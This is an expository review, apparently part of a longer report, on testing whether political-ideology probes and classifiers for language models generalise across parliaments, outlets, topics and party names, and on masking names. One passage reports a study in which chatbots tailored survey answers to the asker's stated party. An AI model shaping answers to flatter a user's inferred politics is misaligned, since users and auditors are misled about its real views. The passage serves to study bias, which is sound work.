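In another experiment, Hirst and colleagues added the left-wing parties to the opposition. In the 36th Parliament, this grouped them with the conservatives, which should have substantially lowered accuracy if the classifier relied on ideology. Accuracy in question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. In the 39th Parliament, it grouped them with the Liberals, who are ideologically closer to them, yet accuracy fell further, from 88.3% to 78.2%.

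Party role didn't fully explain performance. Hirst and colleagues also trained a classifier on members who had sat in only one of the two parliaments, so that the data included both sides in both roles. It was 81.7% accurate for question period, compared with 51.9% for always choosing the larger side. The classifier could therefore identify a member's side regardless of who was in power. It may have relied on ideology, or on members' habit of naming their opponents, since "liberals" was a strong sign of a conservative in both parliaments.

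The European Parliament has no government and opposition in the Canadian sense, so Hirst and colleagues used it as a comparison. Their classifier separated left from right with 62.3% accuracy on texts of 267 words and 78.5% on texts of 6,666 words, where guessing gives about 50%. Without the government-opposition divide, it seems to have relied more on words that sound ideological, such as "unions" and "equality" on the left and "competitiveness" on the right. But "socialist", "greens" and "christian" also ranked high, because members often mention their own political groups and Hirst and colleagues left those names in the text. They also split each member's speeches into several documents and do not report keeping each member's documents in the same set when dividing the data for training and testing, so the classifier may have recognised some speakers.

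Hirst and colleagues suggest that party role may matter less in the United States, where party discipline is weaker and the executive doesn't sit in Congress. It could still affect Tam's probe on congressional tweets, because one of the probe's most heavily weighted features responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration. If the probe learned to treat attacks on the president as Republican, it could give a Democrat's attack on President Trump a Republican score.

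### From speeches to articles and press releases

When Yan and colleagues tested their word-pair classifiers on a different collection from the one they were trained on, the best AUC was 0.67, for classifiers trained on congressional speeches and tested on articles from Salon and Townhall. In the opposite direction, the AUC was 0.59. A technique for transferring classifiers between kinds of text raised these figures only to 0.69 and 0.60.

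Yan and colleagues tested whether these scores were low because the classifiers had learned accidents of their training data and missed a partisan signal that both collections share. They kept only the word pairs that occurred at least five times in each collection, which made the results worse. They also added congressional speeches to training sets that already contained some of the articles. This never improved the results, and it made them worse once the training set included 10% of the articles. They infer that sounding like a Townhall columnist and sounding like a Republican in Congress are different concepts, at least as far as word pairs can express them.

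When Yan and colleagues applied each of their 40 single-topic classifiers only to articles on the same topic, the AUC rose to 0.74. For the five topics on which party was easiest to predict within Congress, including health insurance and climate change, it was 0.82. Differences in the parties' choice of broad subject can't explain these results, but shared slogans might, because phrases spread from Congress to the media. Among new three-word phrases that appeared in both within 50 days, the median phrase appeared in Congress six days before it appeared on the websites.

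Classifiers transferred much better between two kinds of text by the same politicians. A classifier trained on House members' floor speeches predicted party from their press releases with an AUC of 0.99, and one trained on press releases reached 0.93 on speeches. These figures are close to the results within each kind of text (0.94 for speeches and 0.98 for press releases). But both kinds of text came from the same members, so a classifier could still use the name of a member's district or a favourite local cause. It also had all of a member's speeches or up to 100 of their press releases, much more text than a single article.

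Even these near-perfect classifiers captured little of the ideological variation within a party, and so did a regression that Yan and colleagues trained on the speeches to predict DW-NOMINATE directly. Noise in DW-NOMINATE probably doesn't fully explain this, because scores that another researcher had estimated from politicians' Twitter followers agreed well with it even within each party. A text score can therefore perform almost as well in a new venue and still measure little more than party.

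### Unseen outlets

For news articles, the most important shift is to an outlet the classifier has never seen. Baly and colleagues removed the names of authors and outlets, but ordinary classifiers still failed this test, probably because they relied on writing style. Topic is an unlikely explanation, because AllSides collects articles from the left, centre and right on each subject. The training set without the 12 test outlets had 22,969 articles rather than 26,828, but that difference is too small to explain the failure.

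Baly and colleagues tried two corrections, and both helped on unseen outlets. The first adds an adversary, a second classifier that tries to name the outlet from the main model's internal representation. Training rewards the representation for predicting ideology and penalises it for revealing the outlet:

loss = L_ideology − λ · L_outlet

L_ideology and L_outlet are the errors of the two classifiers, and λ sets the balance between them. The method can't remove all information about the outlet without also removing almost all information about ideology, because articles' ratings nearly always match their outlet's.

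The second correction trains the model on groups of three articles. The first is an anchor (a), the second has the same leaning but comes from a different outlet (p), and the third has a different leaning but comes from the anchor's outlet (n). The loss is

loss = max( D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0 )

where D is the distance between two representations and ε is a margin. The loss disappears only when the anchor is closer to the article with the same leaning than to the one from the same outlet, by at least ε. This produced sizable improvements over standard models. It depends on a small number of articles, however. Two articles from one outlet can have different ratings only if at least one of them departs from the outlet's own rating, and only about 3% of the articles do.

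Background information about the outlet improved the predictions further. Using it makes sense for a service that rates newspapers, because a newspaper's reputation is a useful guide to an unfamiliar article. But it would make a probe worse at measuring the ideology of the text itself.

Better labels may help more than either correction. Baly and colleagues describe a competition to detect extremely partisan news, in which teams could train on 754,000 articles that carried their outlet's label or on part of a set of 1,273 articles that people had labelled individually. All the top systems did best when trained without the larger set.

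### Recent tests on unseen datasets

Newer language models have not removed the problem. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, gathered 12 American datasets of articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and short statements. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses texts of a class or assigns that class wrongly. Their most reliable starting model was POLITICS, which other researchers had already trained on political news. After further training on a single dataset with left, centre and right labels, it averaged 81.1 on that dataset and 46.4 on the others. With only left and right labels, the averages were 88.0 and 62.8. Guessing would score about 33 with three labels and 50 with two.

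In an extreme case, a model trained on podcast descriptions scored 99.5 on other descriptions from the same dataset but averaged 62.5 on other datasets. All episodes of a show share one label, so the model could have reached 99.5 by recognising the show.

More varied training data narrowed the gap but did not close it. When Volf and Simko trained a larger model, DeBERTa V3 large, on all but one of their datasets, it averaged 75.4 on the datasets it had trained on and 66.2 on the one left out. On the articles Baly and colleagues collected, it scored 89.0 when some of them were in the training data and 64.3 when none were. Even 64.3 is inflated, because Volf and Simko used this same dataset to tune the training settings and choose which saved version of the model to keep. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether their models had learned to recognise outlets.

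A high score on an unseen dataset may only mean that its texts are easy to classify. The same model scored 96.2, without training on them, on statements that GPT-4 had written to represent liberal or conservative views. Real people are less typical of either side, and Volf and Simko cite earlier classifiers that were over 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65% accurate on tweets by ordinary users. A probe trained on tweets from Congress could likewise be less accurate on text from a chatbot's users.

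The most encouraging results come from *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2026), which trained 13 language models to predict which of six parties would agree with a text. The labels came from parties' reactions to speeches in the Bundestag, the German parliament, and from their official answers in Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide that asks for agreement or disagreement with policy statements. These labels reflect stance much more closely than the author's party does.

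The best model had an F1 of 0.84 on held-out material of the same kinds as its training data. On tweets by members of the Bundestag, its predictions matched the author's party 86.4% of the time for tweets of at least 100 words, but the leading models were right only 50% to 65% of the time on short tweets. Speeches by some of these politicians were probably in the training data, so the test didn't fully rule out that the models were recognising speakers' habits.

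Schneider and colleagues then scored political articles from 33 German newspapers and compared each newspaper's average score with its rating by a panel of readers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best model was off by 0.185 on average. Adjusting the parties' positions on the scale reduced this to 0.172, but the adjustment was fitted to the same newspapers, so 0.185 is the fairer measure. The models had never trained on newspapers, so this result suggests that some of what they learned applies to them. The evidence is weaker if most newspapers were rated near the centre, because always guessing the average rating would then also give a small error. A newspaper's score can also reflect which subjects it covers, in addition to the positions it takes on them.

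### Political neurons that work across topics

A left-right probe uses one direction for every issue, so it can carry over to a new topic only if the language model represents, say, being conservative on immigration in much the same way as being conservative on guns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, investigated this in four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They examined individual neurons, the units inside a layer, instead of using probes, and looked for those that changed when they trained a model to lean left or right.

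For each of six topics, they trained one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers. They ran both copies on the same text and gave each neuron a score for how much its activation differed:

S = √( Σ (a_right − a_left)² / N )

Here a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the two copies, and the sum runs over the N tokens of the answers. Roughly the top 5% of neurons were selected for each topic. Neurons selected for all six topics, about 4.35% of the models' neurons, counted as general political neurons. The rest, about 0.65%, counted as topic-specific, even if they were selected for five of the six topics.

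By these figures, about 87% of the neurons selected for one topic were selected for every topic. The overlap may reflect a shared left-right representation, but it may also arise because the score favours neurons with large activations that change easily under any training. Such neurons would appear on all six lists even if they had nothing to do with politics. Repeating the procedure with copies trained on formal and informal answers would show how much of the overlap is political.

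Zhang and colleagues' next experiment is more persuasive. They took the selected neurons' activations from a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it generated answers. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved the answers to the right on all six topics, whereas inserting those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic. GPT-4o-mini judged only whether each answer leaned left or right, so some of the shift may have been in vocabulary or persona rather than position.

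Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the general neurons explain why a model trained to lean right on one topic shifts on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, this spillover averaged 0.63 on a scale where −1 is left and 1 is right. Freezing the general neurons during training reduced it to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce it. They describe the improvement as 20.6%, which appears to be the absolute difference of 0.21, or about a third of the original spillover. The other two thirds must have another cause, and for training on science the freeze made almost no difference (0.55 against 0.51).

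These results give some reason to expect that a probe trained on several topics would keep part of its accuracy on a new one. They also suggest that a single direction would miss what is specific to each topic. The same score could then correspond to a strong position on guns and a mild one on immigration, which would make comparisons across topics unreliable.

But shared neurons don't guarantee a shared direction. The general group contains thousands of neurons, and a model could use them in different combinations for different issues. The overlap between topics may also reflect party. Training a model to give conservative answers about race could teach it to write as a conservative, and it could then give the usual conservative answers on the economy.

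Researchers could test this more directly by training one probe per topic, applying each to the other five topics, and measuring the cosine similarity between the probes' directions. If the directions were similar and each probe scored about as well on the other topics as on its own, a single left-right direction would be a reasonable summary. If each probe worked only on its own topic, a probe trained on all six together could still have a high average score by combining six separate signals.

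### Holding out authors, topics and dates for a probe

Kim and colleagues tested their probes on unseen lawmakers and then on news outlets. They couldn't hold out a topic because their prompts didn't mention any.

Tam's tweets would allow tests on unseen authors, topics and dates, but every test should hold out authors. If a researcher held out every tweet about abortion but trained on other tweets by the same politicians, the probe could still recognise the authors. Hirst and colleagues point to an earlier classifier that separated the most liberal from the most conservative US senators with up to 94% accuracy. Of the 50 senators in its test set, 44 were also in its training data, and its accuracy fell as low as 52% on moderate senators.

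Using different authors for training and testing, the researcher could hold out one topic at a time, and then train on tweets from one presidency and test on tweets from the other. A word-count model trained and tested on the same splits would show how much of any drop in performance comes from new vocabulary. Reporting the cross-presidency results separately for tweets that attack the president would show whether the probe classifies opposition to the president as conservatism.

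## Does the reading change when only the party name changes?

Holding out authors, topics or dates changes many features of the texts at once, so a drop in the probe's performance has several possible causes. A name substitution test changes only the party name. Researchers attribute the same statement first to a Democrat and then to a Republican, and measure how far the probe's score moves. They then reverse the statement's position and measure the change in score again. If swapping the name moves the score much further than reversing the position, the probe is mainly detecting the name.

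### Running the test on a probe

The researcher first needs statements that take a clear position without naming anyone, and a reversed version of each that changes as few words as possible. Raters who see no party names should confirm the position of every version. The researcher then makes three copies of each version that differ only in their opening, such as "A Democratic senator said", "A Republican senator said" and "A senator said".

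The party name should come before the statement. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so the activation at a token can reflect only that token and earlier ones. If the name were the last word, the probe would score little more than the name. If the name comes first and the text ends with the same words, a shift at the last token means the model has carried information about the speaker through the whole statement.

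The researcher runs every version through the language model, applies the finished probe without retraining it, and calculates two averages:

name effect = average of (score with a Republican named − score with a Democrat named)

stance effect = average of (score of the conservative version − score of the liberal version)

The first average compares versions of the same statement, and the second compares opposite statements with the same name, so topic and style largely cancel out. Swapping one Democrat's name for another's gives a baseline for how much the score moves when the name changes but the party doesn't.

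A probe's scale is arbitrary, so the effects also need to be compared with a known difference. For the probe on congressional tweets, that could be the gap of 0.166 between the average Republican and the average Democratic tweet. A name swap that moved the score by 0.05 would equal 30% of that gap. Tam doesn't report such a test. Kim and colleagues did vary only the name, but their prompts contained no statement whose position they could reverse.

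### A two-by-two example

Suppose a probe gives negative scores to Democratic text and positive scores to Republican text. An invented test on gun control produces these scores:

| Statement | Democrat named | Republican named | Change due to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| For gun control | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Against gun control | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Change due to stance | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

Changing the party name shifts the probe's score by 1.0, while changing the stance shifts it by 0.2, so the name has five times as much effect as the stance. Yet if every Democrat in the natural data supports gun control and every Republican opposes it, the only scores are −0.6 and 0.6, and the probe makes no errors on that data.

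Natural data of this kind can't reveal the problem, however many texts the researcher collects. The probe in the table follows the formula

score = 0.5·name + 0.1·stance

where name is −1 for a Democrat and 1 for a Republican, and stance is −1 for and 1 against gun control. A much better probe, with weights of 0.1 for name and 0.5 for stance, would also give −0.6 and 0.6 on the natural data. The two probes differ only on the unusual combinations. For a Republican who supports gun control, the first gives 0.4 and the second gives −0.4.

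The first probe gives every Republican a positive score, so a researcher who checks it against party labels will find no mistakes, even on those combinations. The mistakes appear only when the researcher checks it against stance. If all four combinations are equally common, the probe identifies the stance correctly half the time, no better than guessing. Its AUC for stance would still be 0.75, because it orders the two statements correctly whenever the names match. The two effects therefore describe this probe better than a single performance score.

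### Party labels and human coders

No one appears to have published this test for an ideology probe. The closest experiments are the Austrian ones described earlier, in which people, and later language models, judged statements on immigration under different party labels. In the original version, *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) randomly assigned party labels to the statements that human coders read, and left some statements unlabeled. A typical statement began "We [Greens] stand for", and other versions replaced "Greens" with another party's name.

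According to the abstract, coders chose the anti-immigration category less often for the radical right. This seems to be a mistake, because in a later reanalysis of the original data, the far-right Freedom Party's label made judgements more negative.

*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) reports that reanalysis and is the journal version of the language-model experiment mentioned earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B each repeated the full set of judgements ten times. Unlike the human coders' judgements, the models' were also affected by the labels of mainstream parties. The Social Democrats' label made a "positive" answer 6.7 percentage points more likely, about half the effect of the Greens' label.

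The models also seem to depend on labels more than people do, though the size of the difference is uncertain. In their preprint, Vallejo Vera and Driggers use the same type of statistical model to compare how the Greens' label affects people and language models. The label raised the chance of a "positive" answer by 22 points in people and 45.6 points in language models. The 45.6-point effect is for a statement of average slant. The 13.9 points reported earlier is much lower because it is roughly an average over all statements, including many that are too clear for a label to matter. Part of the difference between people and models may also arise because the models answer more consistently. Ten people disagree for reasons unrelated to party, and this noise makes the estimated effect of a label smaller.

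Changes in individual answers are easier to interpret. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the Social Democrats' label, GPT-4o changed 18% of its "neutral" answers to "positive" and none to "negative". People changed similar shares of their neutral answers in each direction, as they might if they were simply undecided. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

The party labels made no systematic difference on 200 other Austrian statements, most of them about less divisive issues. This suggests that the models used a party's name to infer its likely position, and could infer little where the parties had no well-known positions. If changing the party name moved a probe's score as much on road maintenance as on immigration, the probe would probably be detecting the party itself. If the name affected the score only on divisive issues, the language model might instead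 have used the party to interpret the statement.

### Source names in newer models

Newer models still respond to a source's name. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a preregistered experiment that collected 2,976 ratings from six systems, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment used pairs of opposing arguments about American AI policy, Germany's limit on government borrowing, and Swiss nuclear energy. The models saw each argument attributed to different sources in separate requests. Most ratings scored the argument's strength from 0 to 1.

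The effect of the source depended heavily on the argument. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.359 when it came from the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it came from College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.742 for CODEPINK and 0.721 for College Republicans.

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of the party name depends on the text. The gun-control example has no interaction, because the name adds 1.0 to both statements. In Loi's example, an average name effect of about 0.13 in favour of College Republicans would describe neither text well. Researchers who test a probe should therefore publish all four scores, not just the two averages.

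Three of the systems had interactions above 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison, but GPT-4o and Jev, a specialised evaluator, stayed below that level on every pair. Loi cautions that a small interaction doesn't prove that a system is insensitive to sources. The ratings also concern argument strength, which is less closely related to stance than the Austrian coding question was.

The stated source of a statement can change a model's response even when the prompt names no party. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, varied the stated source of 4,800 statements and collected 192,000 assessments from four models. As Loi recounts, one statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement without a source and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese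 person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government, so it apparently relied on the source's expected position over the statement's wording.

### A change of persona in the activations

The closest experiment on activations changed the role the model was playing. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained probes to separate true from false statements and acceptable from unacceptable actions. The training examples were uncontroversial, and the model had no assigned role. They then told the model to respond either as "an American liberal Democrat" or as "an American conservative Republican" and applied the probes to controversial material, including 360 statements on topics such as climate change and election integrity.

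The probes gave the same statements politically slanted scores for truth and morality, depending on the role set in the instructions. This held for ordinary linear probes, probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, and probes built from hand-picked words such as "true" and "false". A few words in the instructions can therefore change how a fixed probe scores otherwise identical text.

The experiment doesn't isolate the party name, since each instruction also contains "liberal" or "conservative". A cleaner version would compare a conservative Democrat with a conservative Republican. The probes measured truth and morality rather than ideology, so the size of the effect on an ideology probe is unknown.

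Other results from the study suggest why a party name might do more than shift an ideology probe's score by a fixed amount. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on a liberal-conservative axis and a good-bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had no assigned role, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). In the liberal role, words nearer to "liberal" also tended to be nearer to "good" (0.75), and in the conservative role, words nearer to "conservative" tended to be nearer to "good" (0.79).

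If an ideology probe's direction overlaps slightly with the good-bad axis, changing the speaker from a Democrat to a Republican could change how much approval of a policy adds to the score, or even reverse its effect. In a two-by-two table of stance and party, the effect of stance would then differ between the parties. But this is an inference from personas, and naming a speaker in a quotation may affect the activations much less than instructing the model to adopt that speaker's views.

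### When should a name change the score?

A name effect isn't always a mistake, because the speaker's party can help show what a sentence means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which probably means helping immigrants if the Greens say it and restricting immigration if the Freedom Party says it. The Austrian coders also seem to have used party labels when statements were ambiguous.

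This defence doesn't extend to explicit statements. If a senator says that Congress should reject a bill on background checks, the senator's party may help to explain the motive, but the statement opposes the bill whichever party the senator belongs to. Loi similarly distinguishes claims that readers can inspect directly from testimony they must take partly on trust. The position of an explicit statement is something readers can inspect directly. For testimony, Loi defends considering the source, but wants readers to judge the source and the argument separately.

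To judge a probe, researchers could ask people to classify the statements without party names, then measure how much adding a name changes the probe's score, separately for statements everyone classified the same way and statements people found unclear. A large effect on only the unclear statements could reflect sensible interpretation, but a large effect on the clear ones would show that the score was a poor measure of stance.

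As with topic, whether a name should affect the score depends on the probe's purpose. A monitor that checks whether a chatbot's summary of a speech is slanted shouldn't score the summary as conservative merely because the speaker is a Republican. Even when a name helps clarify the meaning, the language model's associations with it may be wrong or out of date, particularly for a politician who has changed position.

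### Implausible pairings

Swapping party names creates some statements that the named party would be unlikely to make. A model may treat a pro-immigration statement from the Freedom Party as sarcasm, a misquotation or a change of position. The probe's score would then partly reflect the model's response to the mismatch between party and statement.

In an exploratory audit of Claude Sonnet 4, Loi found that a mismatch between an argument and the politician it was attributed to could raise or lower its rating. An argument for keeping Germany's borrowing limit scored 0.65 without a source and 0.60 when attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democratic leader, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's support for public investment. In another run, an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to Christian Lindner, who is known for fiscal conservatism,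 because the model treated his supposed change of mind as evidence that the economic problem was serious. Each run presented the sources one after another in a single conversation, so their order may also have affected the ratings.

Researchers can exclude sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, as Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) did in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. Their example is "US President Donald Trump", where another politician's name would make the title wrong.

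But researchers can't exclude every unlikely pairing of party and position, because separating the party name from the stance requires Republicans who support gun control and Democrats who oppose it. They can make these pairings less strange by writing "a Democratic member of Congress" instead of naming someone whose views are well known. They can also include issues on which each party has members on both sides. If changing the party name has a large effect only for well-known politicians with clearly uncharacteristic positions, surprise is a likely explanation.

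### Names that carry more than party

Replacing "Nancy Pelosi" with "Mitch McConnell" changes the speaker's party, but also their gender, home state and reputation. Researchers can reduce such confounds by using many names from each party and matching the groups by gender, office and fame. Plain party labels avoid most of these confounds, but testing with them doesn't show how the probe would respond to the names in real texts.

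Elbouanani and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven language models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. Each sentence had a male and a female version, so that pronouns would match the name. Across six languages, the models tended to judge sentences more favourably when they named a left-wing or centrist politician, and less favourably when they named one on the right or far right.

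A control experiment replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. The political differences largely disappeared, which is good evidence that most of the effect came from associations with real politicians. Small differences remained, with women's names judged slightly more positively than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names judged more negatively. The same control would suit a probe. Only the part of the name effect that disappeared with invented names could reflect the politicians' party or reputation.

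These names identify who a sentence is about rather than who wrote it. This matters for a probe trained on partisan tweets because Republicans often name Joe Biden to attack him. Adding his name to a criticism could therefore move the score towards the Republicans, even though naming him as the author could move it towards the Democrats.

A party name can also identify the person asking. In 2026, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs* examined this by having models answer survey questions for askers with different stated affiliations.

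*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied the asker's identity from an open Democrat, through researchers at the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation, to an open Republican. In every model, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' fell steadily, or almost steadily, from the Democratic asker to the Republican one. Answers to the Heritage researcher differed considerably from the default, while answers to the Center for American Progress researcher differed little from those to an academic with no stated leaning. So if a user's party changes a probe's score in a chatbot conversation, the probe may be detecting a real change in the answer the model is about to give.

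A substitution test should report the effect of a name separately for the author, the target and the asker. If naming Biden as the target moved a score by 0.3 and naming him as the author moved it by −0.3, the average would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that his name made no difference.

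## How much of the problem does masking remove?

Name substitution measures how much a probe depends on party names. Masking is meant to remove that dependence by replacing names or topic words with placeholders and recording new activations from the edited texts. No one appears to have published a test of masking on an ideology probe. The available evidence comes from text classifiers and prompted models, so it shows which clues masking leaves behind, but not how a probe would score with masking.

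### Four levels of masking

The table applies four levels of masking to an invented tweet. Each row also keeps the masks from the rows above it.

| Words masked | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| None | Democrats and @ACLU are wrong. As I told Fox News, Congress must reject Biden's amnesty bill and secure the border. #BidenBorderCrisis |
| Party names | PARTY and @ACLU are wrong. As I told Fox News, Congress must reject Biden's amnesty bill and secure the border. #BidenBorderCrisis |
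| Politicians, handles, organisations | PARTY and ORGANISATION are wrong. As I told Fox News, Congress must reject PERSON's amnesty bill and secure the border. HASHTAG |
| Outlet names and bylines | PARTY and ORGANISATION are wrong. As I told OUTLET, Congress must reject PERSON's amnesty bill and secure the border. HASHTAG |
| Issue vocabulary | PARTY and ORGANISATION are wrong. As I told OUTLET, Congress must reject PERSON's TOPIC bill and secure the TOPIC. HASHTAG |

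Researchers can find party names with a word list. *Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (2023) has such lists for the United States and Canada, with "liberal" and "progressive" among the words for the Democrats and "conservative" among those for the Republicans. "Liberal" and "Conservative" are party names in Canada but usually describe a position in the United States, so masking them in American texts removes information about stance. Lists also miss names spelled differently from their entries. The Canadian list, as printed, has "jagmeeet singh" for the politician Jagmeet Singh, so an exact search would miss the correct spelling. Masking party names also removes the stance from a text like "Vote the Democrats out", which is only about the party.

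Handles are easy to find because they begin with "@". For other names, researchers need a register of politicians or a named-entity recogniser, a program that labels the names of people, places and organisations. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which studied evasive political answers, used a recogniser and compared two kinds of placeholder. With a single placeholder, "John said that Mary Johnson was responsible" becomes "PERSON said that PERSON was responsible". Numbered placeholders distinguish the two people. They would also preserve the structure of "Biden is right and Trump is wrong", but a reader still couldn't tell which side the author supported.

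Some names are parts of longer words. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* masked posts by Spain's three main party leaders. It also replaced "sanchismo", a word derived from the prime minister's name, and 54 party slogans that the researchers picked by hand from 203 common hashtags. They left other politicians' names in place because removing them would have emptied many posts of content, especially posts about corruption. A hashtag such as "#BidenBorderCrisis" contains a name, a topic and a stance, and masking it removes all three.

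Researchers can find outlet names with a list, and bylines from their position on the page. Removing them loses little information about stance, except where a writer praises or attacks the outlet, but it leaves house style in place. Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues (2021), in *Masking and Transformer-based Models for Hyperpartisanship Detection in News*, trained classifiers to separate left-wing, mainstream and right-wing articles. Two of the strongest signs of a mainstream article were "cnn" and "said". Masking outlet names would remove "cnn" but leave "said", which news reporters use to introduce quotations.

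Issue words are the hardest to mask without losing the author's stance. In the invented tweet, "amnesty" both identifies the topic and expresses disapproval of the bill. With the word masked, a reader can tell that the author wants a bill rejected, but not whether that is the liberal or the conservative position. Keyword lists can also match phrases unrelated to the topic. The Spanish researchers had to exclude "inquilino de la Moncloa" (the tenant of the prime minister's residence) from their housing keywords.

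Researchers can mask every word except the most common ones in the language, which avoids the need to list topic words. Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues did this with 1,555 articles from nine publishers, written around the time of the 2016 US presidential election. They masked both the training and the test articles, and always tested on publishers absent from the training data. Their best classifier that could work with masked text, a support-vector machine, had an average F1 of 0.70 across the three classes when given the full text. With only the 500 most common English words visible, it scored 0.57. Guessing would score about 0.33, so the classifier kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over guessing when nearly all names and topic words were masked.

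That result doesn't show that the classifier detected stance from common words, because the strongest features in the masked articles were fragments such as "out" and "you", which suggest differences in style. Masking the 500 most common words and keeping the rest gave a higher score, 0.66. *Unmasking Bias in News* (Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that the score rose as more words stayed visible, from the 100 most common up to 5,000. BERT reached 0.86 on the unmasked articles, but neither version of the study reports testing it on masked ones.

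### What a placeholder still reveals

Replacing a name with a placeholder hides which name the writer used, but still shows that the writer used one. In the Spanish dataset, the placeholder that replaces the three leaders' names appears in 5% of posts by Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister (157 of 3,252), and in 23% of posts by the two opposition leaders (944 of 4,047). In the opposition's posts, it nearly always stands for Sánchez. Attributing every post with this placeholder to the opposition would be correct 86% of the time, although the opposition wrote only 55% of all posts.

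The congressional tweets contain a similar clue. The rule for senators' tweets labelled a tweet Republican if it contained any partisan name, regardless of which person or party it named. Its accuracy would therefore stay at 65% if all those names were replaced with one placeholder. Researchers could remove this clue too by selecting texts so that placeholders are equally common in both parties' texts.

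Context can also reveal the masked name. After masking, one post by the opposition leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo accuses an unnamed politician of boasting about jobs and growth while Spain trails the rest of the European Union. Anyone who follows Spanish politics would guess that he means the prime minister. Language models are trained to predict words from their context, so the activations after the placeholder may well encode the same guess.

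The author's own role is often just as clear. The Spanish researchers searched 1,075 masked posts for signs that the author spoke for the government, opposed it or attacked a rival camp, and found them in 46% of all the posts and 77% of those about corruption. These figures are too low because the search missed many posts with no obvious marker word, such as one in which Sánchez promises "we" will spend €2,275 million. The researchers conclude that masking "removes names, not positions". Keeping positions is useful for measuring stance, but masking also leaves in the author's government role, which is a clue to party.

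### Masking names in a detector of political claims

*Masking Actor Information Leads to Fairer Political Claims Detection* (Dayanik and Padó, 2020) compares models trained with and without names. The models were trained to find political claims, not to predict ideology. A claim here is a statement about a specific future action that someone supports or opposes, such as "Angela Merkel called for swift tax cuts".

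Dayanik and Padó trained a German version of BERT on 959 newspaper articles about the 2015 immigration debate. The model found 78.0% of the claims by people and groups that appeared more than three times in the data, but only 74.5% of the claims by those that appeared once. They concluded that the model relied too much on familiar names. They trained a second model with personal names masked and a third with pronouns masked as well. They also tested all three on articles from other newspapers about the future of nuclear energy in Germany after the Fukushima disaster.

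| Result | No masking | Names masked | Names and pronouns masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2, immigration | 63.7 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| F2, nuclear energy | 33.4 | 35.8 | 34.8 |
| % of claims by rare actors found, immigration | 74.5 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| % of claims by rare actors found, nuclear energy | 44.9 | 48.5 | 46.2 |

F2 is a version of F1 that penalises missed claims more heavily than false alarms. On immigration, masking did not significantly change F2, though the model then found more of the claims by rare actors. On nuclear energy, masking names raised F2 by 2.4 points, but the change of topic, period and newspaper had lowered it by 30, so dependence on names explains only a small part of that drop.

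Dayanik and Padó also tried an adversary, similar to the one Baly and colleagues used to hide the outlet. It penalised the model for encoding how often an actor appeared. F2 fell to 62.6 on immigration and 31.3 on nuclear energy, so masking the names worked better.

Masking names would probably lower an ideology probe's score more than it lowered the claim detector's. Claims often follow a name, and a placeholder still shows that someone is speaking. But it hides who that person is, which is the useful information for predicting party. The masking also presumably missed some names, since the recogniser that found them had an F-score of 83.0 on a standard test.

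### Party clues in ordinary conversation

Text that isn't about politics can still reveal a writer's party. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Tam probed, to guess whether Debate.org and Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats. The Debate.org users had stated their party. The researchers inferred Reddit users' party from their well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and excluded both forums from the test.

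On single texts outside the "Politics" category, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.606 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Using only the predictions it reported being most confident in, and combining them for each user, raised these scores to 0.685 and 0.799. Llama scored lower on single texts, at 0.595 and 0.520.

Some of this supposedly non-political text was political, since the Reddit forums outside the "Politics" category include "FOXNEWS", "climateskeptics" and "MarchAgainstNazis". Lee and colleagues therefore trained a filter to remove texts that resembled political ones. On the remaining texts, GPT-4o still scored 0.670 per user on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. The Reddit filter was not very accurate (F1 of 0.673), so some political text probably got through.

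One way to choose words for masking would be to find those that one party uses much more than the other. Lee and colleagues measured this imbalance for each word as

f = p_R / (p_R + p_D)

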